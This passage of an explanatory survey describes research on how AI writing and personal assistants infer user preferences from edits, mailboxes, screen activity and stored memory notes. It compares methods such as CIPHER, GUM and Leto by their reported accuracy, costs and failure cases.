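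3. Merge. A language model reduces the three phrases to what they mostly have in common, "brief and direct".
4. Draft. That phrase goes into the prompt, and the model writes an email with a greeting of 4 tokens and an apology of 60.
5. Observe. Ines deletes the greeting and all but 12 tokens of the apology. The round costs 4 + 48 = 52.
6. Explain. Since 52 is above a threshold δ, here 10, the model compares the two versions and describes in a short phrase what they suggest about her general style. It might write "no greeting, brief apologies".
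7. Store. The program saves the new phrase with the vector from step 1.

The first draft is generic because the assistant has nothing to retrieve yet. After that, a single edit is enough to influence the next draft.

If Ines had changed only three tokens, the program would have skipped step 6 and stored "brief and direct", the preference it had used to write the draft. Gao and colleagues added this rule because a model asked to explain a very small edit concludes that the user has no preference, when the draft may have needed little change because it already followed one.

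The explanation in step 6 covers only what Ines changed. She had no reason to change the direct tone, so the new note doesn't mention it, and later drafts will keep that tone only if older notes are retrieved with the new one. This is a reason to retrieve several notes rather than one. The procedure also doesn't specify when a preference applies, so "No greeting" can resurface whenever a request looks similar, even if the recipient is a client Ines has never written to.

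### Two hundred rounds with a simulated user

In the main test, GPT-4 wrote the drafts, inferred the preferences and played the user in place of real people, for 200 rounds of summarizing documents and 200 of writing emails from notes. The simulated user's preferences depended on the type of text, which the assistant was not told. For example, the simulated user wanted encyclopedia articles summarized in bullet points and news summarized as playful stories. Emails to friends had to be informal with no closing, while reports to superiors needed a professional greeting and closing.

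GPT-4 was first asked whether the draft already matched the preferences it had been assigned, and it edited the draft only if it answered no. Without that question, it rewrote drafts that needed no changes.

The table gives the total edit cost in tokens, averaged over three runs. MPNET and BERT are two models for turning text into vectors.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
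| One general preference, from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One general preference, from all edits so far | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits copied into the prompt (MPNET) | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| The same, with the model first naming the preference | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER, five retrieved preferences (MPNET) | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| CIPHER, five retrieved preferences (BERT) | 35,811 | 8,391 |
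| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

For summaries, learning one preference for everything was worse than learning nothing, because no single preference fits a user who wants bullet points in one place and bedtime stories in another. CIPHER reduced editing by up to 32% for summaries and 73% for emails. It also took less computation than copying old edits into the prompt, because a phrase describing a preference is much shorter than two versions of a document. But even its best results needed four to five times as much editing as when the assistant was given the true preference.

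CIPHER's bigger saving came on emails, even though it failed to match them with similar past ones. With MPNET, about 25% of the past emails it retrieved were of the right type, which is what random picking among four types would give, compared with about 76% of the documents to summarize. Lessons that suit any email might explain the saving, but the two methods that learned one general preference saved only 14% and 21%. Whatever the cause, the result isn't evidence that CIPHER can tell a note to a friend from a report to a superior.

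The most common failure was in explaining the user's edits. The model often missed that the user wanted short sentences, or that a story should address the reader as "you". Some preferences took only a few examples to learn. By round 19, after about four encyclopedia articles, CIPHER had noted that the user wanted bullet points. Others, such as second-person narration, were missing from an early sample of its notes but appeared in one from round 102.

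Real people took part only in small checks. In one, three people edited a mix of 20 summaries, and their total edit distance averaged 211 tokens for CIPHER's summaries and 98 for those written with the true preference. They edited to match preferences the researchers had given them, rather than their own.

### When real people do the editing

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of this experiment twice, first with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. One learning method put the last five edits into the prompt, and another kept a running list of inferred preferences. Neither method retrieved notes by situation, because each user wrote for only one audience.

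With simulated users, both methods reduced editing after one example and then stopped improving. With real people, who each worked through ten summaries, only the group with the running list improved. The eight people in that group had mostly just cut sentences, which Gröner and Chiou took as a sign of fatigue. One of the model's notes correctly stated that the user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it included no lengths, and later summaries stayed as long as before.

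The people also edited differently from the simulated users. Their summaries for children averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for GPT-4o's. Edit distance only weakly predicted satisfaction. Its correlation with participants' ratings of how well a draft suited the audience was −0.32, so it accounted for about a tenth of the variation in those ratings.

Gröner and Chiou analyzed results from 30 of the 64 people who finished. They excluded 18 for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, which they took as a lack of effort. A looser filter gave similar conclusions. But an assistant in everyday use can't filter its users, and CIPHER would have counted those 16 unchanged summaries as successes.

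People may leave a draft unchanged for reasons other than approval. For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked writers to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Edits were so much rarer and smaller than expected that the researchers dropped edit distance from their first study's analysis and recorded only whether a writer had changed anything. Some writers were probably satisfied, and others may have settled for a paragraph that was close enough. Gröner and Chiou discuss the related criticism of PRELUDE that a finished draft anchors the person editing it. On this view, an edit shows the least a user would accept, which may differ noticeably from what they would have written.

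Edits still seem to reflect personal style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people who edited AI drafts to sound like themselves rated the edited versions about half a standard deviation closer to their own style than the originals. Afterwards, 58 of them said they would prefer to keep working this way, and 20 said they would rather write without AI. Those 20 put more weight on the drafts' lack of originality. That complaint is hard to learn from edits because a draft with nothing interesting in it gives the user little to correct.

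### Changes of style and changes of fact

Suppose Ines also changes "next week" to "Thursday", because the draughtsman has just phoned her. The assistant could not have known about the call. If it concludes from the edit that she likes precise dates, it may start to invent them.

The largest collection of real edits comes from 30,000 medical encounters in which an AI product drafted the notes and clinicians corrected them. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition or change that the model's input didn't support, such as an observation that nobody had said aloud.

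Jeong and colleagues split each revision into atomic edits, the smallest changes that serve a single intention. They then ask whether each edit changes clinical content or only presentation, whether the input supports it, and whether it reflects a standard all clinicians share or one clinician's habits. Ines's "Thursday" would count as an unsupported change of content, and her missing greeting as a personal change of presentation.

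They tested the effect on training with partly artificial data, because real edited notes are private. Small models drafted summaries of hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 revised the drafts to match what a clinician had written about each patient. Training on all the revisions brought later drafts closer to the clinicians' versions but also made the models add unsupported content. Removing the unsupported edits and the personal ones avoided most of that harm and kept much of the gain. An assistant for one person would sort the edits the same way but keep the personal ones.

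*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt to do a simpler version of this sorting. The system helps someone run a seminar series by inviting speakers, chasing replies and filling dates. After the user edits an email, a model compares the two versions and decides whether the changes concern format and style. If they don't, as when the user corrects a date, the model outputs "No learning needed". Otherwise it writes a short record of what changed and at what stage, without guessing why the user made the change. In the prompt's example, a user replaced "Best regards," with "Thanks," in a first email to someone called Jack.

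CIPHER would turn that edit into a general phrase such as "informal closings" and leave out that the email was to Jack. The DoubleAgents record includes his name, so when the model later drafts an email to somebody else, it can assess whether the preference applies. The prompt for new emails includes these records and an instruction to check that they suit the recipient.

The system handles decisions about content differently. If a speaker asks to present by video and no existing rule covers the request, the system stops and asks the organizer. The organizer's answer becomes a written policy for later cases.

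Ten people used DoubleAgents on two consecutive days to schedule talks with simulated speakers. Their ratings of effort fell from 3.20 to 1.88 on a seven-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. One participant said the drafts now matched their style better and needed fewer edits. Two organizers also used it for three real events, for 4 to 12 days each. These results don't show the effect of separating style from fact on its own, because users were also revising policies and templates and getting used to the program.

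### Asking for the reason

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMail*, present a program that asks users for a reason when they change a draft, which in effect turns an edit from implicit into explicit feedback. The program saves the answer with the old text, the new text, the recipient and the occasion. In a later email, the user can select a passage and press a Quick Fix button, which finds earlier changes that fit and offers to apply them. Saved fixes in the study included "don't be too humble" and "remove the pleasantries".

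A second feature stores the circumstances of a successful email, such as how well the writer knows the recipient and which of them has more power. When writing a similar email later, the user starts from those settings and adjusts them.

Sixteen people aged 23 to 32 tried the program on emails that they found difficult, such as turning down a request from a relative. Each first used Gemini's chat window with Gmail, and then wrote three emails with PersonaMail, which ran on a Gemini model too. The average times were:

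| | Describing the email | Revising the draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Gmail | 6 min 2 s | 9 min 22 s | 15 min 24 s |
| PersonaMail, first email | 10 min 21 s | 7 min 30 s | 17 min 51 s |
| PersonaMail, later emails | 4 min 18 s | 4 min 37 s | 8 min 55 s |

The later emails took 42% less time than the one written with Gemini and Gmail, and participants rated them as highly as their first PersonaMail email. Quick Fix accounted for about a third of the revisions in the later emails. So a handful of edits from one or two emails, with reasons attached, were enough to help with the next one.

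It is unclear how much of the time saving came from PersonaMail's learning. Everyone used the tools in the same order, and the three PersonaMail emails were deliberately similar so that there would be something to reuse. Someone writing a third email to refuse a favour in one afternoon would probably get faster with any tool, and nobody wrote a second or third email with Gemini and Gmail for comparison. About two thirds of the time saved between the first and later PersonaMail emails was also in describing the email, where the stored circumstances help, rather than in revising it.

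PersonaMail depends on users knowing why they made a change. Several participants said Quick Fix captured things they found hard to put into words, which suggests the example may matter more than the stated reason.

### What people choose and what they say matters

To learn when to offer a draft, an assistant could ask users what makes them want one, or it could watch which emails they ask for help with. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, compared the two approaches with 50 people who handle email at work.

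GPT-5 wrote 16 short scenarios covering every combination of four features: urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, from an important sender or a less important one, and routine or new. Participants imagined being a project manager at a large technology company. Each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the scenario in each pair where they would rather have an AI draft, making 750 choices in all. They then ranked the four features by importance.

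Lai and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices. Effort correlated with the scenarios' scores at 0.597, sender and type at 0.244 each, and urgency at about zero. But urgency came first in the ranking, and it appeared in 66% of people's reflections at the end, compared with 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I didn't feel like writing it".

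To measure what this mismatch would cost an assistant, they turned each view into a rule with fixed weights:

| Rule | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Behaviour | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

In one scenario, a director needs a few percentages updated on a slide within the hour. In another, the same director wants a full quarterly report next week. The sender and type are the same in both, so helping with the slide ranks higher under the stated weights (40 against 30), while the report ranks higher under the behavioural weights (55 against 0).

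The behavioural rule correctly predicted 27 more of the 750 choices than the stated rule, a small but statistically significant difference. It predicted 18 more than equal weights. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 55.2% of the time, so none of the rules predicts the choices well.

Even that small lead is somewhat inflated, because the behavioural weights came from the same 750 choices that the rule then had to predict. Lai and colleagues ran a fairer test with a machine-learning model, using choices it hadn't seen in training. It reached 60.5%, still significantly better than the stated priorities.

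The stated rule may also misrepresent what people said. On average, they ranked urgency and effort nearly equal, at 2.06 and 2.18, where 1 is most important, but the rule gives urgency a third more weight. It also applies one average ranking to everybody, so its score doesn't show how well Ines's own priorities would predict her choices.

The invented scenarios are a bigger problem. Nobody had a real deadline, which could easily make urgency matter less than it would at work. Several of the low-effort emails needed only a yes or no, or an attachment, so there was hardly anything for an AI to draft. The study's measure of behaviour also consists of participants' statements about an imaginary inbox. A record of which drafts people requested, kept and sent would be a better test.

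Lai and colleagues conclude that assistants should learn from use rather than from settings pages. Their results modestly support this for one kind of self-report, people's accounts of what drives their choices. An instruction such as "never use bullet points" is different because the user is stating a wish, not explaining a pattern in their own behaviour.

To apply the behavioural rule, an assistant would also have to estimate how much effort a reply takes before the user has written anything. In the study, the researchers decided in advance which emails were hard to answer. For a real inbox, they suggest looking at the length of the thread, the variety of recipients, and whether the message contains one question or several, but they haven't tested any of these signals.

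## Inferring preferences from mailboxes and screen activity

Most of what a mailbox, calendar or photo library contains has nothing to do with the assistant, unlike replies and edits, which respond to something it wrote. Ines's concert receipt came from a ticket seller, her calendar is full of meetings that clients proposed, and her screen shows whatever she happens to open. An assistant that can read all this may have years of evidence on its first day, which eases the cold start, but it has to work out what, if anything, each item shows about Ines.

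A message Ines sends is in her own words, though she chose them to suit the recipient. If she tells a friend that she can't stand phone calls before ten, she has stated a preference, but not to the assistant. A message she receives mostly shows what somebody else wanted from her. A receipt shows a purchase on her account, and a photo shows where a camera was.

### Whose preference a message shows

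*Building Personal Intelligence*, a technical report from Google (Venkatachary, 2026), describes an error very close to Ines's case. Google's assistant might infer from a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user enjoys the music and suggest nearby concerts, even though the tickets were a birthday gift for the user's brother.

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much such a receipt should count. It combines the probability of a claim before the evidence arrives (the prior) with the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true and if it is false:

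P(fan, given receipt) = P(fan) × P(receipt if fan) / [P(fan) × P(receipt if fan) + P(not fan) × P(receipt if not fan)]

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the prior probability that Ines likes heavy metal is 0.2, and the chance of finding such a receipt is 0.3 if she does and 0.05 if she doesn't. The numerator in Bayes' rule is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The denominator is 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10, so the probability that she is a fan rises to 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60.

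The assistant then finds a note from Ines to her brother: "Happy birthday, enjoy the concert!" If she likes metal, she probably bought the tickets for herself, so the chance of such a note is, say, 0.1. If she doesn't, the tickets were probably a present, so the chance is, say, 0.6. The new probability that she likes metal is (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20. The receipt was six times as likely if she was a fan, and the note is six times as likely if she isn't, so they cancel and the probability returns to its value before the receipt. The note is also evidence about her brother's tastes.

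An assistant that never finds the note stays at 0.60. It can also go wrong by counting one purchase several times. The ticket seller may send a reminder, and the mail program may add the concert to Ines's calendar. If the assistant treats these as independent evidence, each as strong as the receipt, its estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.90 and then 0.98.

A large amount of evidence doesn't always help. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives the example of a user who has hundreds of photos taken at a golf course but doesn't love golf. He goes because he loves his son. A keen golfer might have just as many photos, so another hundred wouldn't show which explanation is right. With α = 40, the formula that Hu and colleagues used for television would give 300 photos a confidence of 12,001, treating the repetition as near-certainty. One booking for a round of golf while the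 son was away would be more useful.

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common these mistakes are. The researchers had 465 phone users in the United States install an app that read their calendar, contacts, current location and ten photos. Language models then made five inferences about each person. Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. Of the inaccuracies participants described, 11.9% were true of somebody else and 18.7% had the timing wrong. One inference was that the user had a personal connection to a horse, but the person next to the horse in the photos was the user's daughter.

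These rates may not apply to tastes, because the models were older open ones and the researchers asked for sensitive claims about topics such as money and health. The most common fault, at 33.3%, was a wrong assumption about income, for example that someone in a wealthy area must be wealthy.

### How Personal Intelligence finds its evidence

Google launched Personal Intelligence in January 2026 as an optional part of Gemini, its assistant. It first connected Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's Copilot could also connect to Gmail and Google Drive, and that Anthropic had launched an agent that works in a user's files.

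The main technical difficulty is size. Gemini 3, the model at launch, could take in a million tokens at once, but Venkatachary writes that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed this by orders of magnitude. The system therefore has to choose what the model sees, and it answers a personal request in three steps:

1. Search. The model works out what information would help and calls search tools for the connected apps. These build on dense retrieval, the kind of similarity search that CIPHER used to find past requests.
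2. Select. The system picks out useful pieces from the results and combines them into an input that fits. Google calls this context packing.
3. Reason. The model works across the selected emails, photos and other records to write an answer.

In Venkatachary's example, a user asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip. The model searches recent emails for the hotel booking and arrival time. It also looks for past restaurant reservations, which the user didn't mention, because they may show what kind of food the user likes. The model can look up the hotel's address, but it has to infer the user's taste in restaurants. A wrong guess about taste is harder for the user to notice than a list of restaurants in the wrong city, because it only makes the list a little worse.

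When a question doesn't need personal information, the system skips most of this work and answers faster. The report doesn't explain how context packing ranks competing passages. It describes a design but gives no accuracy figures and little other evidence of how well the design works.

### The errors Google lists

Venkatachary does give a fairly candid list of known errors. One of them, planning a whole trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, comes from misusing a correct inference. Most of the others come from getting the user wrong. Google doesn't trace them to particular steps, but the design suggests where each probably starts:

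| Error | Google's example | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's taste | Concert tickets for a brother | Reasoning: the model credits the purchase to the account holder |
| Undone purchase | Suggesting the sequel to a book that the user returned | Search misses the return, or reasoning ignores it |
| Missed divorce or death | Suggesting an anniversary dinner with a former partner | The evidence: no message may state the change |
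| Confused dates | Treating an upcoming application deadline as past | Selection drops a date, or reasoning misreads it |
| Confused relationships | Taking a mother for a grandmother | Reasoning about ambiguous text |
| Forgotten correction | Suggesting a steakhouse a week after "I don't usually eat steak" | Storage, or search at the next request |

With the returned book, as with the birthday note, a second email changes the meaning of the first. A search for books the user bought will find the order confirmation but may miss a refund notice that contains only an order number. Even if the search finds both, the model can still err. Venkatachary reports that it often treats a transaction record as a completed action. A designer could reduce the problem by making the assistant look for a cancellation or refund whenever it relies on a purchase.

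Better search may not help an assistant notice that a user has divorced. People rarely email themselves the news, and years of photos and dinner bookings still show a couple. The main change may be that new ones stop appearing, and a search for "anniversary dinner" will return bookings from past anniversaries.

The meaning of a date often depends on the surrounding text. A reader can't interpret "The deadline is next Friday" without knowing when it was written, and a summary can easily leave that out. A similar problem affects video. *SERUM* (2026), which describes a method for labelling what people do in recordings, reports that models that label a recording in one pass tend to conflate different times. Its method makes several passes, using the earlier labels as context. Human reviewers rated the final labels as more accurate than the first ones.

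Who a family word refers to depends on the speaker. If Ines's sister writes "Grandma is coming on Sunday" in a message meant for her children, "Grandma" is Ines's mother. A model that interprets the message from Ines's point of view will mistake her for Ines's grandmother.

An assistant may fail to save a correction, or fail to retrieve it later. "I don't usually eat steak" sounds more like a remark than an instruction, so the system may never save it. Venkatachary notes that this problem is more common with ambiguous wording. Even if the system saves the remark, a later request for "somewhere nice for dinner" may retrieve three old steakhouse bookings instead of the correction. The correction should outweigh the bookings because it is explicit feedback, but similarity search alone gives it no extra weight.

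### What Google has added since January

Google's help page *About personalization with Connected Apps* now also lists Contacts and Google Wallet, which includes payment information, as sources. It describes "insights" about users, their relationships and the people around them. When Photos is connected, and depending on the user's settings, Google infers interests, relationships and places visited, partly by matching the user's face with the time and location of each picture.

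This sounds closer to a standing profile than to the separate search for each request that Venkatachary described. Gemini can also use the insights before the user asks for anything. Its Daily Brief feature shows upcoming tasks, mainly from Gmail, Calendar and chats. Google says it draws on Personal Intelligence to suggest next steps towards longer-term goals. An inference about what someone wants can therefore affect them even when they haven't made a request that would show whether it is relevant.

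Two updates in November 2026 make mistakes easier to find. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports on a page where users can see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers about them. *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) says the page shows what Gemini has learned from conversations, so it may not list a guess based on a concert receipt.

The other update lets users connect Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app to AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, according to Stein's *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours* (2026). An icon below each tailored answer will soon show what personal context AI Mode used, according to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026). Users can then reply with a correction such as "I'm no longer a vegetarian".

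The icon would let Ines trace a concert suggestion to the receipt. She might also delete the receipt from her mailbox, but Google warns that deleting or changing data in a connected app may not affect Gemini until days later.

### Keeping a confidence for every claim

Personal Intelligence, as Google described it in January, starts from a request and looks for evidence. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, start from the evidence. Their program, a General User Model or GUM, watches what a person does and writes down claims about them before anyone asks a question. It calls each claim a proposition and gives it a confidence. The process runs continuously:

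1. Observe. The program takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks, and a vision model describes what is on the screen. Emails and notifications can serve as observations too.
2. Filter. A language model blocks material that the user would probably not want recorded, such as a bank password.
3. Propose. The model explains what the observation suggests, writes a proposition, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. It also estimates how soon the proposition will go out of date.
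4. Retrieve. The program looks for older propositions on the same subject.
5. Revise. The model compares the old and new propositions with the observations behind them, and then rewrites them with new confidences.

One researcher's screen showed an ice cream recipe video alongside a paper in progress. The GUM recorded that the user "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6. Later the researcher sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, and the GUM added a second proposition, also with a confidence of 6. It then merged the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised the confidence to 10.

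The revision step has the same purpose as Bayes' rule, but the language model writes a new rating without using a formula to derive it from the old one. A 10 seems high for two incidents, especially as the claim now describes a general habit rather than something the user did. Ratings can also fall, and a proposition that reaches zero stays on record but no longer appears in normal searches.

The program could use Ines's birthday note to lower the confidence in "likes heavy metal" on the day she sends it, so it would not have to find the note months later, when she asks what to do on Saturday.

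### How accurate the claims are

Shaikh and colleagues tested GUMs with people in two studies, using open models from 2024 and early 2025. In the first, 18 people, mostly from one university, let the program read their last 200 emails, excluding promotional and social media emails. Each person then judged whether ten of the program's propositions were accurate. In the second, five people, all within two degrees of separation from the researchers, let it monitor their screens for five days.

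The researchers scored the confidences with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated confidence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. The last two rows of the table, added here for comparison, show the scores a program would get by giving every claim the same confidence.

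| | Email | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 5 |
| Propositions judged accurate | 76% | 79% |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Always giving the average accuracy | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always giving 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Shaikh and colleagues describe the confidences in both studies as well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the claims are true. The email result supports this only modestly, because the confidences did barely better than assigning 0.76 to every claim, although choosing that number requires knowing the average in advance. In the screen study, they did worse than assigning 0.5 to every claim. Most of the error came from claims that were true more often than their ratings implied. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence because it leads an assistant to ask or wait when it could have acted. In the email study, every proposition that the GUM had rated 10 and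 participants judged was accurate.

Retrieval and revision made little difference to accuracy. A version of the program without either scored 74%, and a version that revised propositions without proper retrieval scored 73%. But the second version had a Brier score of 0.36, so retrieving the right earlier evidence greatly improved the program's confidence estimates. Participants also preferred the full program's propositions in direct comparisons.

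An accuracy of 76% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a proposition can be accurate without revealing a preference. One accurate proposition was that the user is aware that investments can lose money, which is true of most adults. Some errors were more serious. In one case, the GUM recorded the subject of a phishing email as the user's own interest, with fairly high confidence. Other models of users gave too much weight to a single hobby or a recent purchase. Two hundred emails are enough to produce plausible claims, but the account they come from may reflect only part of its owner's life.

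### From what people do to why they do it

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems like GUM record behaviour without explaining it, which is also the problem with the golf photos. Its method groups observations from a day, infers motives from them, and then looks for motives that recur across days. For example, GUM stated that one participant used a particular timer website. The newer method inferred that the same person used productivity tools with the intention of working, but often only after tasks had piled up.

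Nine real users recorded their screens for at least four days and rated statements of both kinds from −3 to 3. The inferred motives scored much higher for revealing something important (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). With so few people, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

Four days may also be unrepresentative of a person's usual life. In a separate group of 12 people, one participant found that several statements described her only as she was during spring break. Another was told that his cooking with friends conflicted with his research. He agreed that the two competed for time but not that this was a problem. A preference for spending his time that way would explain the same evidence.

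A system that only observes has no direct way to discover such mistakes. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant built partly on GUM that also learns from what happens after it offers help or stays silent. Coco treats an offer as a mistake if the user dismisses it, and treats its silence as a mistake if the user later gets stuck or asks for help.

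Ten people used Coco for a week. The researchers scored it from 0 to 1, based on how many of its offers were welcome and how many of the users' needs it caught. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten users received no helpful suggestions on the first day, so years of saved files would not have removed this cold start. There was no comparison group. The researchers also counted a need as missed only if the user asked for help, so a user who gave up asking would have raised the score.

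In a larger test with four simulated users, the best version scored 0.48 after learning from examples of when each user wanted help. It scored 0.39 when given the user's full description instead, and 0.19 with neither. Its false alarm rate rose from 5% with neither to 25% after learning from the examples.

Over a week, one researcher's own copy changed when it offered help. By the second day, it had learned to offer help when the word "TODO" was on the screen. By the fifth, it did so only when the user was filling in the gap, not just scrolling past.

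## Storing, finding and revising preferences in written memory

An inference about a user helps only if it is available to the model when it's needed. Suppose Ines told her assistant in March not to disturb her before ten. At 8:20 one June morning, a client's email arrives, and the assistant must decide whether to alert her. The model has no information from the March conversation unless training has changed its weights or software puts the instruction back into its prompt. A memory system puts it back into the prompt, usually as a short written note.

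### From a remark to a note

A language model first extracts claims from the conversation, writing each as a statement that makes sense on its own, such as "Ines doesn't want messages before 10:00". It can easily miss passing remarks. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, give the example of a runner who states a best time of 27:12 over five kilometres and months later mentions in passing a new best of 25:50. If the model misses the new time, the old one stays on record as the runner's best.

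*Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) limits the damage from poor extraction by keeping all conversations and using the extracted facts to index them. When a fact matches a request, the model also receives the original messages, so it sees a qualification such as "unless it's urgent" even if the fact omits it. A message that no fact points to is still hard to find.

Next, the system writes the claim, and it must decide whether the claim concerns a subject already on file. One conversation may produce a note about "quiet hours" and another a note about "earliest contact time". If the system treats these as separate subjects, a change to one leaves the other unchanged. In one of Qin and Lu's tests, extraction alone produced 346 entries for 239 distinct subjects. Their system therefore compares the names of entries by similarity and asks a model to say in one word whether close matches mean the same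 thing.

The timing of this step matters too. When OpenAI introduced saved memories in 2024, ChatGPT wrote them only during a chat and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. These notes went out of date. Since 2025 a background process has also drawn on past chats, and in June 2026 OpenAI launched a new memory system built on that process. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's internal evaluations, ChatGPT's score for following preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, and its score for staying accurate over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. It isn't clear what part real users played in these evaluations.

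When a request arrives, the system has to retrieve the relevant notes, usually by similarity search. This works well if the request resembles the note. But an email about a leaking roof that arrives at 8:20 a.m. doesn't resemble an instruction about mornings, so the search may miss the instruction even when it applies.

Finally, the system has to revise its notes. New evidence can support a note or be a reason to replace it, narrow its scope or withdraw it. Deleting a chat, however, doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT made from it, according to OpenAI.

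### Full history, retrieved notes or a standing profile

A developer can avoid most of these steps by giving the model the user's whole history with every request. The system can instead retrieve a few notes or passages for each request, as CIPHER did with its phrases about past edits. A third option is a standing profile, a short file included in every prompt.

The costs differ greatly. Chen and Paracha compared several systems on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long, artificial chat histories:

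| What the model received | Tokens per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 111,569 | 51.6% |
| Similar passages from the history | 9,813 | 66.4% |
| Leto's retrieved facts and their sources | 1,185 | 73.2% |

At 50 requests a day, the full history would take about 5.6 million tokens and Leto's retrieved notes about 59,000. Writing the notes also takes tokens, which the table does not include.

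The low score for the full history partly reflects the model, GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024. Stronger models make better use of long histories. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on deliveries, in-store services and travel bookings for 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences. Between tasks, each assistant received new conversations and records of browsing, orders and reviews, some of them irrelevant. Preferences appeared, lapsed or changed over time. GPT-4.1 played the users.

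The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 50.3% with the full history, 45.4% with notes it kept itself, and 43.0% with retrieved records. The five next-best configurations also did worse with their own notes than with the full history. Some weaker models did better with notes. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, rose from 14.0% with the full history to 23.1% with notes. Summarizing the history seems to help models that can't keep track of all of it, but to remove some details that stronger models could have used. Average scores generally fell as a user's history grew, with or without notes.

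A standing profile uses a fixed, modest amount of context and works even when a request doesn't resemble a stored preference. However, the system has to decide what belongs in the profile before it knows what the user will ask, and every request then includes the whole profile.

### When ten o'clock becomes eight

Ines's instruction shows what happens when a preference changes. In May she starts supervising a building site and writes, "You can message me from eight now." In June she writes, "Ignore what I said about eight, that was a mistake." She doesn't mention ten again. Three designs would handle this differently:

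| Design | After the message in May | After the message in June |
|---|---|---|
| Add every note | Both times on file, with nothing to show which is current | Three notes, which the model has to put in order |
| Overwrite | Only "from eight" | No time at all |
| Keep a status | Eight active, ten superseded | Eight retracted, ten active again |

Overwriting the stored preference works in May, but it erases the one fact the assistant needs in June, when the assistant will probably fall back on its default. The assistant also can't explain in July why it sent a message at 8:30 on a day in May, which it could do with a status record.

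Qin and Lu tested this kind of reversal with invented records of where household objects were, rather than with preferences. A mistaken update changed an object's recorded location, and a later message withdrew the update without repeating the original location. Across 140 cases, their system always recovered the original location when it kept replaced entries, and never did when it discarded them. A plain archive of all the messages recovered it 97.9% of the time when the withdrawal came immediately and 92.0% of the time when it came after 32 unrelated events, so most of the benefit came from not erasing anything.

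Marking the current entry matters more when a preference has changed several times. After one change of location, a small model reading retrieved messages was always right. After two changes it was right 72.9% of the time, after four 42.9%, and after eight 25.0%. The relevant messages were nearly always in its prompt, but similarity search had put them in the wrong order. Given the messages in the order they arrived, the same model was right 94.3% of the time after eight changes. The system that updated the current location as each message arrived stayed at 100%. Addresses, diets and projects can change eight times over some years, though few people change their quiet hours that often.

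Keeping old preferences without marking them as outdated can be worse than having no memory. In an artificial test in *TEPA* (2026), users' new feedback reversed their stored preferences. After a full reversal, an assistant that kept adding notes succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for one without memory. Always trusting the latest note also did worse than having no memory. *TEPA*'s method, which explicitly revokes old preferences, performed about as well as no memory overall. The new feedback already contained what the assistant needed, so using old notes was mostly a risk.

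A status field can also be wrong. Qin and Lu found that when their system removed "superseded" messages, its accuracy on questions that required adding things up, such as "how many films have I watched?", fell from 29.3% to 15.2%. The system treated each new film as a replacement for the last one. A system could make the same mistake with tastes and conclude that Ines no longer likes Italian food because she now also likes Thai.

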